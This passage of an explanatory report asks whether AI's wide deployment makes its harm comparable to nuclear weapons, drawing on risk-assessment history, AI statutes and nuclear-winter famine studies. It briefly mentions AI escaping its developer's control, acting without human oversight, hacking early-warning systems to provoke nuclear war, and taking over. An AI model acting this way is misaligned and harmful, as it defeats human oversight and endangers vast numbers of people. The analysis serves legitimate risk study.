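# Does the breadth of AI deployment make its potential harm comparable to nuclear weapons?

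## What is being compared, and who compares it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software for work that once required human thought, from writing programs to reading medical scans. Banks, hospitals, utilities, governments and armies now use it, whereas a nuclear weapon has a single function. Some scientists and politicians hold that AI could do at least as much harm as nuclear weapons, partly because it is used nearly everywhere.

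Neither half of the comparison has a fixed meaning. "Nuclear weapons" can mean anything from one bomb on one city to a war in which the great powers fire most of their arsenals, so it helps to separate three benchmarks: one city destroyed, a regional nuclear war, and an all-out nuclear war. The comparison also depends on which effects of a nuclear war one has in mind. Blast and fire kill within hours, while nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure that soot from burning cities would cause, kills over years. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), argues that nuclear winter is the better analogy because AI disrupts connected systems in complex and uncertain ways. It also argues that comparing AI to a sudden strike invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

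"AI" covers an even wider range, from the systems people use today to superintelligence, a so far theoretical system more capable than people. In September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that US documents will call AI "super intelligence", as Stan reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026), so the same term may now refer to both. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because one is comparing today's chatbots with a full arsenal and the other is comparing a superintelligence with a single bomb.

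### Breadth and degree of control

AI systems differ in their degree of control, meaning how far they decide on their own. A system may advise, act after a person approves, or act without approval. Suppose a hospital buys one to help with drug orders. In the first year, the system reads the patient's record and suggests a dose, and a doctor writes the order or ignores the suggestion. In the second year, the system fills in the order, and the pharmacy receives it once a doctor clicks to approve. By the third year, the system sends routine orders straight to the pharmacy, and nobody checks them unless something goes wrong. Its degree of control has increased each year, though the software may hardly have changed. In practice the levels blur, since a doctor who approves two hundred orders a shift without reading them has more or less let the system act alone.

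Breadth of deployment is the number and variety of activities in which people use AI systems. The hospital could increase breadth by adding AI for scans, theatre schedules and bills, even if all of those systems only gave advice. If it instead used AI only to control its insulin pumps, breadth would be small even though that system acted without approval. People often confuse breadth with this kind of autonomy in public argument. Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, told the Senate on 2 December 2026 that AI "is being deployed in virtually every area of our society", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). His statement describes breadth, but not how much any of those systems may do without approval.

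The hospital's ordering system is an AI agent if it uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps, such as looking up the record, checking the stock and placing the order, instead of only answering questions. Suppose hundreds of hospitals buy the system from one supplier, and an update makes it misread decimal points, so every hospital's system goes wrong on the same morning. This is a common-cause failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier or an attacker. If the bad orders then empty the pharmacies and surgeons have to cancel operations, that is a cascade, in which a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it. Reversibility is whether anyone can restore the state before the harm, how fast, and at what cost. The supplier can withdraw the update within hours, but any deaths it caused are irreversible.

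Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts the same as a thousand certain deaths. Tail risk is the chance of an outcome far worse than the usual ones. A risk multiplier makes another danger, such as nuclear war, more likely or more severe. A general-purpose technology is one, like electricity, that people use across most of the economy.

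### Who has made the comparison

Comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons predate current AI systems. In September 2026, Elon Musk, who now runs the AI company xAI, reminded the public that he had warned twelve years earlier that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons (the Russian agency РИА Новости, *Илон Маск заявил, что ИИ может быть опаснее ядерного оружия*, 2026). A 2022 survey of language researchers used all-out nuclear war as its benchmark for an AI catastrophe.

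The best-known version of the comparison is a one-sentence statement from May 2023, which CISAC quotes. Hundreds of leading figures in AI research and development signed it, declaring that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is about how much attention the risk deserves. It contains no probability or mechanism, and it leaves out the spread of AI through the economy. People who cite it as proof that AI's breadth makes it as dangerous as nuclear weapons are adding a claim that the signatories did not make.

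The claims became blunter in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI developer Anthropic, told Fox News that "We know how to control nuclear weapons" and that nobody yet knows how to control AI. NDTV (2026) reported the interview and the response from Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, who backed Coxon, put the risk of AI killing everyone at more than 10 percent over the next decade, and called the risk from current models low. By "control" Coxon means people's ability to make a system obey, not how much control a hospital gives its software. His comparison also does not depend on how widely AI is deployed, since a superintelligence in one laboratory would presumably worry him just as much.

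Trump answered fears of this kind on 14 September in a series of posts on his social network. "I am the Hoax Buster", he wrote, calling it a hoax that AI would take over and destroy the world. Gulf News' *Calls grow in Washington to treat AI risks like nuclear weapons controls* quotes the posts, in which he likens the fear of AI to warnings about climate change and to the investigations of his links with Russia. He also says that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. These comments don't address what AI systems can do. They also concern a takeover by machines, and a person could share Trump's disbelief in that and still worry about a common-cause failure in the banks.

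A day later, Sanders gave the interview reported in CBS News' *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater" than nuclear weapons* (2026). Asked whether he equated the two, he said no, the potential danger of AI was probably greater. Gulf News adds a caution missing from the headline: Sanders was warning about future systems that people may be unable to control, not claiming that today's AI is as destructive as a nuclear arsenal. The bill he and Representative Greg Casar have announced is consistent with that reading. It would permanently ban superintelligence but pause other advanced development only until federal safety rules exist.

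Bill Gates has since sided with Sanders on the comparison, as EconoTimes reported in *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Be a Greater Danger Than Nuclear Weapons* (2026). In a December speech, after Anthropic announced that it was halting development of its most advanced models, Sanders came closer to arguing from the breadth of AI deployment. He said recent disruptions in air travel, banking and email could be the start of "catastrophic breakdowns" in critical infrastructure. He also allowed that AI might turn out well without safeguards, but said he would "be rather safe than sorry", according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.

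Trump's tone has softened a little. At a chip factory in Phoenix on 4 December, he said of superintelligence that "Sometimes it might be too super" and recommended being "a little bit careful", according to the RealClearPolitics transcript *Trump Warns* (2026). The same day he called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world, according to the Russian business agency ПРАЙМ in *Трамп назвал микрочип самой мощной техникой в мире* (2026). He meant nearly the opposite of what Sanders means, despite the similar wording, because he was talking about the advantage that goes to whichever country wins the race. Countries would want more of a weapon in that sense.

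Other critics attack the people who issue the warnings. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, calls them a "doomsday cult", Gulf News reports. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, suspects the American companies of asking for regulation to slow their competitors and keep their lead, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Professor med KI-advarsel*. He may be right about the companies, but a self-interested warning can still be true, and that motive explains less when the warning comes from a researcher who has resigned or a senator who wants to ban the product.

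### Comparing harm and comparing governance

Scholars have used the nuclear case more carefully than politicians, and mostly for another purpose. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Sophia Hatz, who works on peace and conflict at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, using terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" together with "artificial intelligence". She read titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI's risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending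 existing treaties or law to particular uses of AI.

Those rules suit her purpose, but they would exclude a paper that estimated how many people AI could kill and recommended nothing, as well as a short dismissal of the whole analogy. Her 43 works therefore come from people who found the nuclear case worth studying.

The likenesses they name are that both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, could transform societies, serve civilian and military ends, and matter greatly to the rivalry of states. Often the argument rests on the scale of possible harm, with nuclear weapons as the nearest historical case of a technology that threatens the whole world. The differences are at least as weighty:

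- AI is software, which inspectors find far harder to monitor than nuclear material.
- It is progressing at a speed without precedent.
- Private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology early on.
- Governments share no view of the danger like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.
- AI is a general-purpose technology, and nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device.

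Because of that last difference, scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, though they see arms-race dynamics in military uses of AI.

Hatz finds that such a list does not invalidate the analogy, because writers often use it for purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike. Some borrow concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction, the Cold War logic in which neither side dares to strike first, to describe a standoff in which rival states could sabotage each other's AI projects. Others look for failures to avoid. The Baruch Plan, an early American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, collapsed after the Soviet Union took it for an attempt to lock in American dominance, and an AI treaty that froze one country's lead could well be received the same way. Still others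 point out that statesmen once seriously discussed giving up the bomb, and argue that equally radical proposals for AI should be heard too.

Her finding keeps the analogy useful for people who design rules. It doesn't support the claim that AI could kill as many people as a nuclear war, because that claim does require the two to be alike in how much harm they could do. Comparing harm means asking how much damage each technology could do, how likely that damage is and how long it would last, while comparing governance means asking whether institutions built for one would work for the other.

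The best-known governance comparison is the proposal for an "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Supporters want a similar body to set standards for AI and verify compliance. Critics in Hatz's sample reply that the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules and that diffuse, fast-changing software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Some authors would therefore control the advanced chips on which AI runs, since chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. The parallel is still imperfect, because chips emit no detectable radiation and a released model can spread without them. Even if all these objections are correct, AI could still be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and the difficulty of inspecting it might make it more dangerous.

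People can also compare how strictly AI is regulated without comparing how dangerous it is. Sanders complained that Congress regulates AI less strictly than health departments regulate restaurants, as Common Dreams reports, but he did not mean that the two are equally dangerous, since he warned of the end of humanity in the same speech. In his September interview, however, he used the nuclear analogy both to describe the size of the danger and to justify prison terms of up to 20 years for developers who break his proposed ban. A listener could easily take support for the penalty as evidence about the danger. This report is about harm, so it considers governance only where controls change how likely or how large the harm is.

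Even people who agree that AI could be catastrophic disagree about what would kill people. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) lists an unstoppable disease designed by AI, a nuclear war started by AI, and a thought experiment in which AI turns the Earth into paper clip factories. In the first two, a pathogen or a warhead causes the deaths. A computer science professor quoted in Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026) describes a version of the second, in which AI hacks early-warning systems and so persuades people to start a nuclear war.

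There are three positions on how AI's potential harm compares with that of nuclear weapons. The first is that breadth makes AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons, because a technology inside every important system can bring many of them down together. The second is that breadth makes AI unlike a nuclear weapon, because a general-purpose technology has many separate uses, each with its own harms and safeguards, and no single destructive effect. The third is that AI would reach nuclear scale only as a risk multiplier, by making it easier for people to start a catastrophe with weapons that already exist. The political scientist Ian Bremmer argues something similar in GZERO Media's *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026).

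## Criteria for comparing the harm of two technologies

The simplest way to compare two technologies is by their expected harm. This keeps people from overlooking a common danger because another is more vivid. But two technologies with the same expected harm can have very different worst cases.

Suppose gas heaters kill 100 people every year in some country. Engineers think a dam above the country's capital has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of bursting and killing a million people. The dam's expected harm is a million deaths divided by 10,000, or 100 deaths a year, the same as for the heaters. Over fifty years, the heaters will kill about 5,000 people. The dam will most likely kill nobody, but it has about a 1 in 200 chance of killing a million.

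A death in the flood is no worse for the victim than a death from a heater, but the two dangers differ for the country. It can treat people injured by heaters and learn from the accidents how to make safer ones, whereas the flood would destroy the hospitals and the government and kill the engineers along with everyone else. An analyst could add those losses to the dam's total, but the comparison would then depend mostly on how the harm is described and very little on the multiplication.

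The figure for heater deaths is also more reliable, because the country counts those deaths, while the dam's probability is a calculation. If the true chance of a burst were one in 1,000 a year instead of one in 10,000, the expected harm would be ten times higher. The two rates would be hard to tell apart from the record, since the chance of fifty years without a burst is about 95 percent at the higher rate and 99.5 percent at the lower one.

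### Klinke and Renn's criteria

Risk researchers have therefore looked for other things to compare. Klinke and Renn (1999), in *Prometheus Unbound*, proposed eight criteria for judging hazards as different as dams, epidemics and genetic engineering. One of these, the potential to mobilise the public, covered both social conflict and the unfair distribution of risks and benefits. They later made fairness a separate criterion, bringing the list to nine.

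| Criterion | What it measures | What breadth of deployment does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of damage | How much harm an event could do | Exposes more activities, and the people who rely on them |
| Probability | How likely that harm is | Adds places where a failure can start, though not necessarily a large one |
| Uncertainty | What the probability estimate leaves out, down to plain ignorance | Creates combinations of systems that nobody has tested |
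| Geographic spread | How widely the harm is dispersed | Widens it if the same systems are in use in many places |
| Persistence | How long the harm lasts | Little by itself |
| Reversibility | Whether people can restore the earlier state | Makes a faulty system harder to withdraw if many activities need it |
| Delay | How long after the cause the harm appears | Little by itself |
| Fairness | Whether the people at risk also get the benefits | Exposes people who never chose to use AI |
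| Social conflict | How much fear and protest the risk provokes | Gives more groups a reason to object |

The breadth of AI deployment directly affects two criteria, the extent of damage and its spread. Broader deployment raises the number of people a failure could reach, but how many it does reach depends on whether the systems fail together. Breadth affects the other criteria indirectly, through factors such as whether a hospital has kept staff who can work without the software.

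Spread also needs a wider meaning here than in the original list. Klinke and Renn meant geographic spread, such as a pollutant drifting around the world, whereas breadth here means the range of activities that use AI. A small country that used AI in every ministry, bank and clinic would have great breadth within a few hundred kilometres. Their paper *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* comes closer to this meaning when it describes systemic risks, whose effects often reach fields beyond the obvious area of harm. The worry about AI's breadth is mostly about that kind of spread.

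In their 1999 paper, Klinke and Renn also say that a single number, probability multiplied by damage, is almost enough to assess what they call normal risks, which science understands well and which have no catastrophic potential. For other risks, they think it reasonable to be risk-averse and consider a simple balance of risks against benefits inadequate, because nobody can rule out very bad surprises.

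One classification sorts the risks that need special attention into six classes with names from Greek myth. Nuclear power plants belong to "Sword of Damocles", in which the damage could be very large but the probability is very low. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons belong to "Cyclops", in which people can estimate the maximum damage but not the probability, because it depends on human behaviour. In "Pythia", which includes some uses of genetic engineering, both the maximum damage and the probability are uncertain.

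AI isn't among Klinke and Renn's examples, but its extreme scenarios seem to belong in their class "Pythia". If so, comparing AI with nuclear weapons means comparing a danger of unknown size with one whose size is roughly known. The class "Medusa" is for things that frighten the public although experts find little harm in them, such as electromagnetic fields, and Trump's talk of a hoax amounts to putting an AI takeover there. "Cassandra" is for harm that is likely and serious but so far off that nobody acts, which would suit a slow loss of the skills people need when the software fails. A single technology can belong to several classes, depending on which effect is being considered. Klinke and Renn list sudden climate change under Pythia and gradual climate change under Cassandra.

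### How a reactor came to look safer than a meteorite

The best-known attempt to compare a new technology's dangers with those of familiar ones concerned nuclear power. In the early 1970s, officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, Thomas Wellock. No commercial reactor of the kind in question had ever melted down, so the officials had no record of meltdowns to cite. They put Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in charge of calculating the odds.

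His team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a first failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and follows what could happen next, depending on whether the emergency cooling starts and whether the building around the reactor leaks. A fault tree works backwards from a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, to the pumps, valves or operator errors that could have caused it. Engineers had data on how often pumps and valves fail, so the team could combine those rates to estimate the probability of an accident that nobody had seen. It then worked out the consequences for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population.

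The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It predicted that most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant. With 100 reactors in operation, it put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year. The study's Executive Summary noted that a meteorite was equally likely to strike a US population centre and kill as many. A table in the summary listed these figures alongside those for aeroplane crashes that killed at least 100 people (about one every two years) and hurricanes that killed at least 1,000 (about one every 25 years).

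The comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. According to a footnote, long-term health effects were left out for consistency, because nobody had figures for those of fires or dam failures. But delayed illness is much of what people fear from radiation. By the study's figures, an accident with one chance in a million per reactor per year would kill fewer than ten people at once and cause about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over the following few decades. That adds up to thousands of cancers, none of which appear in the comparison with meteorites. The study reported them elsewhere and correctly argued that they would be hard to detect among the 17,000 cancers a year that the exposed population would have anyway, but deaths that are hard to detect statistically are still part of the harm.

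After fierce criticism and letters of complaint from Congressman Morris Udall, the regulator appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's meltdown probability was too high or too low. The study's summary had given the uncertainty in its probabilities as a factor of five in either direction. The group was certain that the study understated the error in the meltdown probability, but could not say by how much.

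The group found some faults that raised the estimate and others that lowered it. The team had made the cautious assumptions regulators prefer and had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident. But its data were thin, and it treated common-cause failure inadequately, which matters because one fire can disable both a pump and its backup. The reviewers also doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. They pointed out that no set of trees can ever be complete, since an analyst cannot prove that they include every path to an accident.

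The reviewers criticized the Executive Summary most, and it was by far the most widely read part. They found that it understated both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty about their probability, which made it easy to misuse. Hendrie (1979), the commission's chairman, sent Congress a statement in January 1979 withdrawing any past endorsement of the summary. The commission no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable. It told its staff never to compare the study's results with other risks without indicating the wide range of uncertainty.

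Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission history, the accident rescued the study's reputation, because Rasmussen's team had named small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident. It also caused no immediate deaths, as the study expected of a typical meltdown. But the study's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years looked less accurate. Lewis and colleagues had counted some 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors, and at the estimated rate, the chance of a meltdown in that time was only about 1.5 percent. A single accident can't establish the true rate, but it is a reason to suspect that the estimate was too low.

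The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the study as the founding work of its field but calls its risk comparisons unsound. Both judgments seem right. The study was useful for finding which parts of a reactor were most likely to cause problems, but it did not reliably compare the risk from reactors with the risk from meteorites.

### Lessons for AI and nuclear weapons

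A comparison should therefore give the uncertainty together with the estimate. In its instructions to staff, the commission also warns that it is hard to have high confidence in a probability far below anything that experience can confirm. This difficulty affects estimates for both nuclear war and an AI catastrophe, but it is greater for AI. Engineers have a list of a reactor's pumps and valves with known failure rates, but nobody has such a list for the AI systems in a modern economy, let alone for systems that don't exist yet.

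The comparison also needs to count the same kinds of effects for both technologies. Counting only the people killed by blast and fire in a nuclear war, but every long-term effect of AI on health, jobs and politics, makes AI look worse than it is. AI looks less harmful than it is if the count includes the famine after a nuclear war but only the immediate deaths from an AI failure. Both sides also need the same units, because a large figure for deaths, injuries or money lost doesn't imply a large figure for the other two.

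Finally, a comparison should label which frequencies were measured and which were modelled. In the 1975 table, the rate of aeroplane crashes came from records, while the figures for reactors and meteorites were calculated, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged in the text below the table. Most probabilities of an AI catastrophe are a third kind of number, an informed person's judgment, as is Hubinger's estimate of the risk that AI kills everyone. His estimate could still be right, but it should not be compared with an accident rate as though both were obtained in the same way.

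### When risk comparisons mislead

A comparison can mislead even when its numbers are correct. In *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988) advised chemical plant managers on how to talk to their neighbours about risk. In the chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, they rank comparisons in five groups by how likely the public is to accept them as fair. The top group includes comparisons of the same risk at different times, such as before and after the plant installs new filters, and comparisons of a risk with an official standard or someone else's estimate of it. The next group compares alternatives, such as burning waste and burying it. The last group includes comparisons between completely unrelated risks, which they advise managers to use with extreme caution.

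In the chapter's example, a plant manager tells a public meeting that the plant's emissions are less dangerous than the drive to the meeting. The numbers may be accurate, but driving is voluntary, familiar and under the driver's control, and the emissions are none of these. The statement also seems to imply that a smaller risk must be more acceptable, and that people who drive have lost the right to object to the plant. Besides control, familiarity and choice, the chapter lists dread, newness and the potential for catastrophe as things people care about when they judge a risk.

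This ranking measures trust, and the evidence behind it is modest. Sandman himself has since written that later research did not support all of the chapter's "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", though he stands by its advice on the worst comparisons. A comparison can also annoy an audience and still be true. Still, the chapter identifies a real mistake in reasoning, which is to move from how large a risk is to whether it is acceptable without saying so.

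AI and nuclear weapons are largely unrelated risks, so the comparison belongs in the last group of this ranking. Most people who make it want to alarm their listeners, whereas the plant manager wanted to calm them, so the mistake is to overstate the risk rather than understate it. Nearly everyone accepts that nuclear weapons need extraordinary controls. A speaker who calls AI comparable can use that agreement to support similar controls on AI without showing that AI shares the features that justify them. The two technologies also differ on several of the chapter's factors. Millions of people choose to use AI and know it from daily life, while nobody outside a few governments has that kind of contact with nuclear weapons. Familiarity with AI may lead people to underrate its dangers, but hearing it compared to weapons they dread may lead them to overrate those dangers.

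### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Legal definitions of catastrophic risk provide some thresholds for comparing harm. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

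New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. It too counted only harm caused in certain ways, either through the same four kinds of weapons or through a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the threshold of 100 comes from the bill before those amendments.

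Neither definition fits the argument from breadth very well. The faulty hospital software update could kill far more than 50 people, but it would involve no weapon, no escape and probably no crime, and a court might treat the deaths at each hospital as a separate incident. The American definitions mostly describe AI as a dangerous agent or as an assistant to dangerous people.

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either "due to their reach" or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. An annex sets a threshold for reach, under which a model is presumed to have a high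 impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Even so, reach, the number of users, is different from breadth, the number of activities a model is used for. If ten thousand translation agencies all used one model, it would have the reach described in the annex but almost no breadth. Another model with only a few hundred customers could have great breadth if they included hospitals, banks and power companies, and its failure might do more harm.

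The numerical thresholds are far below the harm of a nuclear war. A bomb that killed 100,000 people in one city would exceed California's figure of 50 deaths by a factor of 2,000, and a war that killed a billion would exceed it by a factor of 20 million. The worst reactor accident in the 1975 study, with 3,300 early deaths, would exceed it by a factor of 66. California's figure is closer to the death toll of an airliner crash, which can kill more than 50 people.

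The low figures make sense for deciding which dangers a developer must plan for, since a law that covered only the destruction of a city would be of little use. But they make the word "catastrophic" a poor guide for comparing AI with nuclear weapons, because an AI system could cause a catastrophe in the legal sense every month for a century and kill fewer people than one nuclear weapon.

### Five questions

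A usable test has to be shorter than nine criteria and say more than one number. Five questions cover most of what the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons depends on:

1. How many people could it harm, and does the figure count deaths, injuries or something else?
2. By what route would the harm reach them?
3. How fast would it happen, and would anyone have time to respond?
4. How far could people reverse it, how soon and at what cost?
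5. How probable is it, and does the estimate come from records, a model or someone's judgment?

The questions leave out fairness and social conflict, which matter more to what people should do about a risk than to how much harm it could cause. Uncertainty has no question of its own because it applies to all five. The second question has no counterpart in Klinke and Renn's list. It is needed here because one of the three positions, that AI reaches nuclear scale only through other weapons, depends on it.

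Two technologies can be comparable in harm by one criterion but not by another. A software failure that cut off the power in a dozen countries within a minute would match a nuclear attack for speed, but engineers might restore most of the supply within days. An engineered disease could kill as many people as a regional nuclear war but take months to do it, which would give governments time to respond. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), Masoud Makrehchi, a computer engineer at Ontario Tech University, likens AI to nuclear technology because AI failures could be irreversible and catastrophic, but contrasts the two because AI spreads much faster and has far lower barriers to entry. He asserts the likeness more than he demonstrates it, and he gives no death toll or probability. Anyone who calls the harms "comparable" should therefore say which criterion they are using.

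## How much harm nuclear weapons could do

Nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Armed forces had deployed 4,012 of the usable warheads with missiles and aircraft, and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 of those on high alert. The Federation of American Scientists' *Estimated Global Nuclear Warhead Inventories, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives the same totals, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Kristensen and Korda also wrote SIPRI's chapter on the subject.

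Russia has about 4,400 usable warheads, the United States 3,700, India 190 and Pakistan 170, according to the country table in SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026). These stockpiles limit how large a nuclear war between these countries could be, and at least one well-known estimate assumes more warheads than they have.

### One city destroyed

The only nuclear attacks took place in August 1945, when the United States dropped one atomic bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki. American estimates from the years after the war put the deaths at about 70,000 in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. Japanese scientists who re-examined the evidence in the 1970s estimated that about 140,000 people had died in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki by the end of 1945. The gap remains because the fires destroyed records, and nobody knows exactly how many soldiers, evacuees and forced labourers were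 in the two cities. Neither set of estimates includes deaths from cancers that appeared over the following decades.

A similar bomb could kill more people in a larger city. In one scenario for a war between India and Pakistan, 100 bombs about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb kill 27 million people directly, an average of 270,000 per bomb. A modern warhead many times as powerful might kill more than a million in a crowded megacity. The benchmark of 100,000 deaths is a convenient round figure, but it is near the low end.

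### From fire to famine

In a war that used many nuclear weapons, hunger could kill far more people than the explosions. The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion can set buildings alight kilometres away. The blast wave that follows puts out some of these fires and starts others in the rubble. If there is enough fuel, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, whose heat drives a column of smoke high into the atmosphere.

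Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere is above the rain and can stay up for years. It absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further, while winds spread it around the world. Less sunlight reaches the ground, the land cools quickly, and rainfall declines. Crops ripen too slowly or freeze, and harvests fail on several continents in the same year. Exporting countries then keep their food, and people starve once the stores run out.

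Nuclear weapons would do the most harm indirectly, by disrupting the climate and the food supply, and most of the victims could live in countries that no bomb hit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* also describes how even a limited exchange causes a chain of failures in water, power, trade and finance far from the explosions.

### How many people would starve

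*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) summarises the research behind the best-known death tolls, a 2022 study of famine by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues in *Nature Food*. The team ran a climate model with six different amounts of soot in the upper atmosphere to calculate how sunlight, temperature and rainfall would change over the following years. They then fed those changes into one model of maize, rice, wheat and soybean harvests and another of sea fisheries, and estimated the effects on other crops and livestock.

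To estimate from the harvests how many people would die, the team assumed that international food trade would stop and that people would use up all stored food in the first year. It then worked out how many people each country could feed in the second year on 1,911 kilocalories a day each, if everybody else got nothing. For the figures below, it also assumed that people would eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock. A kiloton is the explosive energy of a thousand tons of TNT.

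| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

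The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. The last is a war in which Russia fights the United States and its allies, and China is also attacked. The study used the 2010 population of about 6.7 billion and did not subtract the direct deaths before counting the hungry, so the last two columns overlap a little. With slightly different assumptions, Robock and colleagues now put the famine deaths from the largest war at about 6 billion.

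In that war, the average temperature over the world's cropland falls by as much as 14.8°C. For comparison, the world was about 5°C colder than today during the last ice age. Calories from the main crops fall by around 90 percent within three or four years, and the remaining food could not feed everyone, however it was shared.

In the smallest war, crop calories fall by about 7 percent, which is worse than any drop since records began in 1961 but still leaves enough food for everyone if countries share it evenly. By the study's count, a halt in trade would have left about 5 percent of people, some 350 million, without food in 2010 even with normal harvests. (The table's figure of 255 million is lower because it assumes that people eat some of the grain now fed to animals.) So the deaths listed for the smallest war depend more on the assumption that trade stops than on the soot. Even with 47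 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food if people wasted none, ate all the grain now fed to animals and shared everything across borders. That much cooperation is hard to imagine after a nuclear war, but these results mean that governments could prevent many of the deaths from a regional war.

Some of the scenarios also look too large. India and Pakistan together have 360 warheads, so they could not fight the war with 500. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, a country is more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. Half of the Indian and Pakistani arsenals would be 180 warheads, and the review's scenario for a small regional war has 150. Both numbers fall between the first two rows of the table, but reaching the widely repeated figure of 2 billion deaths would take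 at least 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each.

The 4,400 weapons in the all-out war are a little over half of the combined American and Russian stockpiles. But in the study, all of them are aimed at urban targets, and the National Academies' largest scenario has only 2,000 warheads. The National Academies also recommend that future scenarios include a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities. An attack aimed mostly at missile silos would probably kill fewer people and burn less.

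The study also left out ways people might adapt that would lower the death toll, such as switching to crops that tolerate cold or growing food that needs little light, like mushrooms. It also did not count shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive fallout or damage to crops from ultraviolet light, which would raise the toll. Robock and colleagues think that current models probably underestimate the harm. They may be right for any given amount of soot, but researchers disagree about that amount more than about any other number in the field.

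### The dispute over soot

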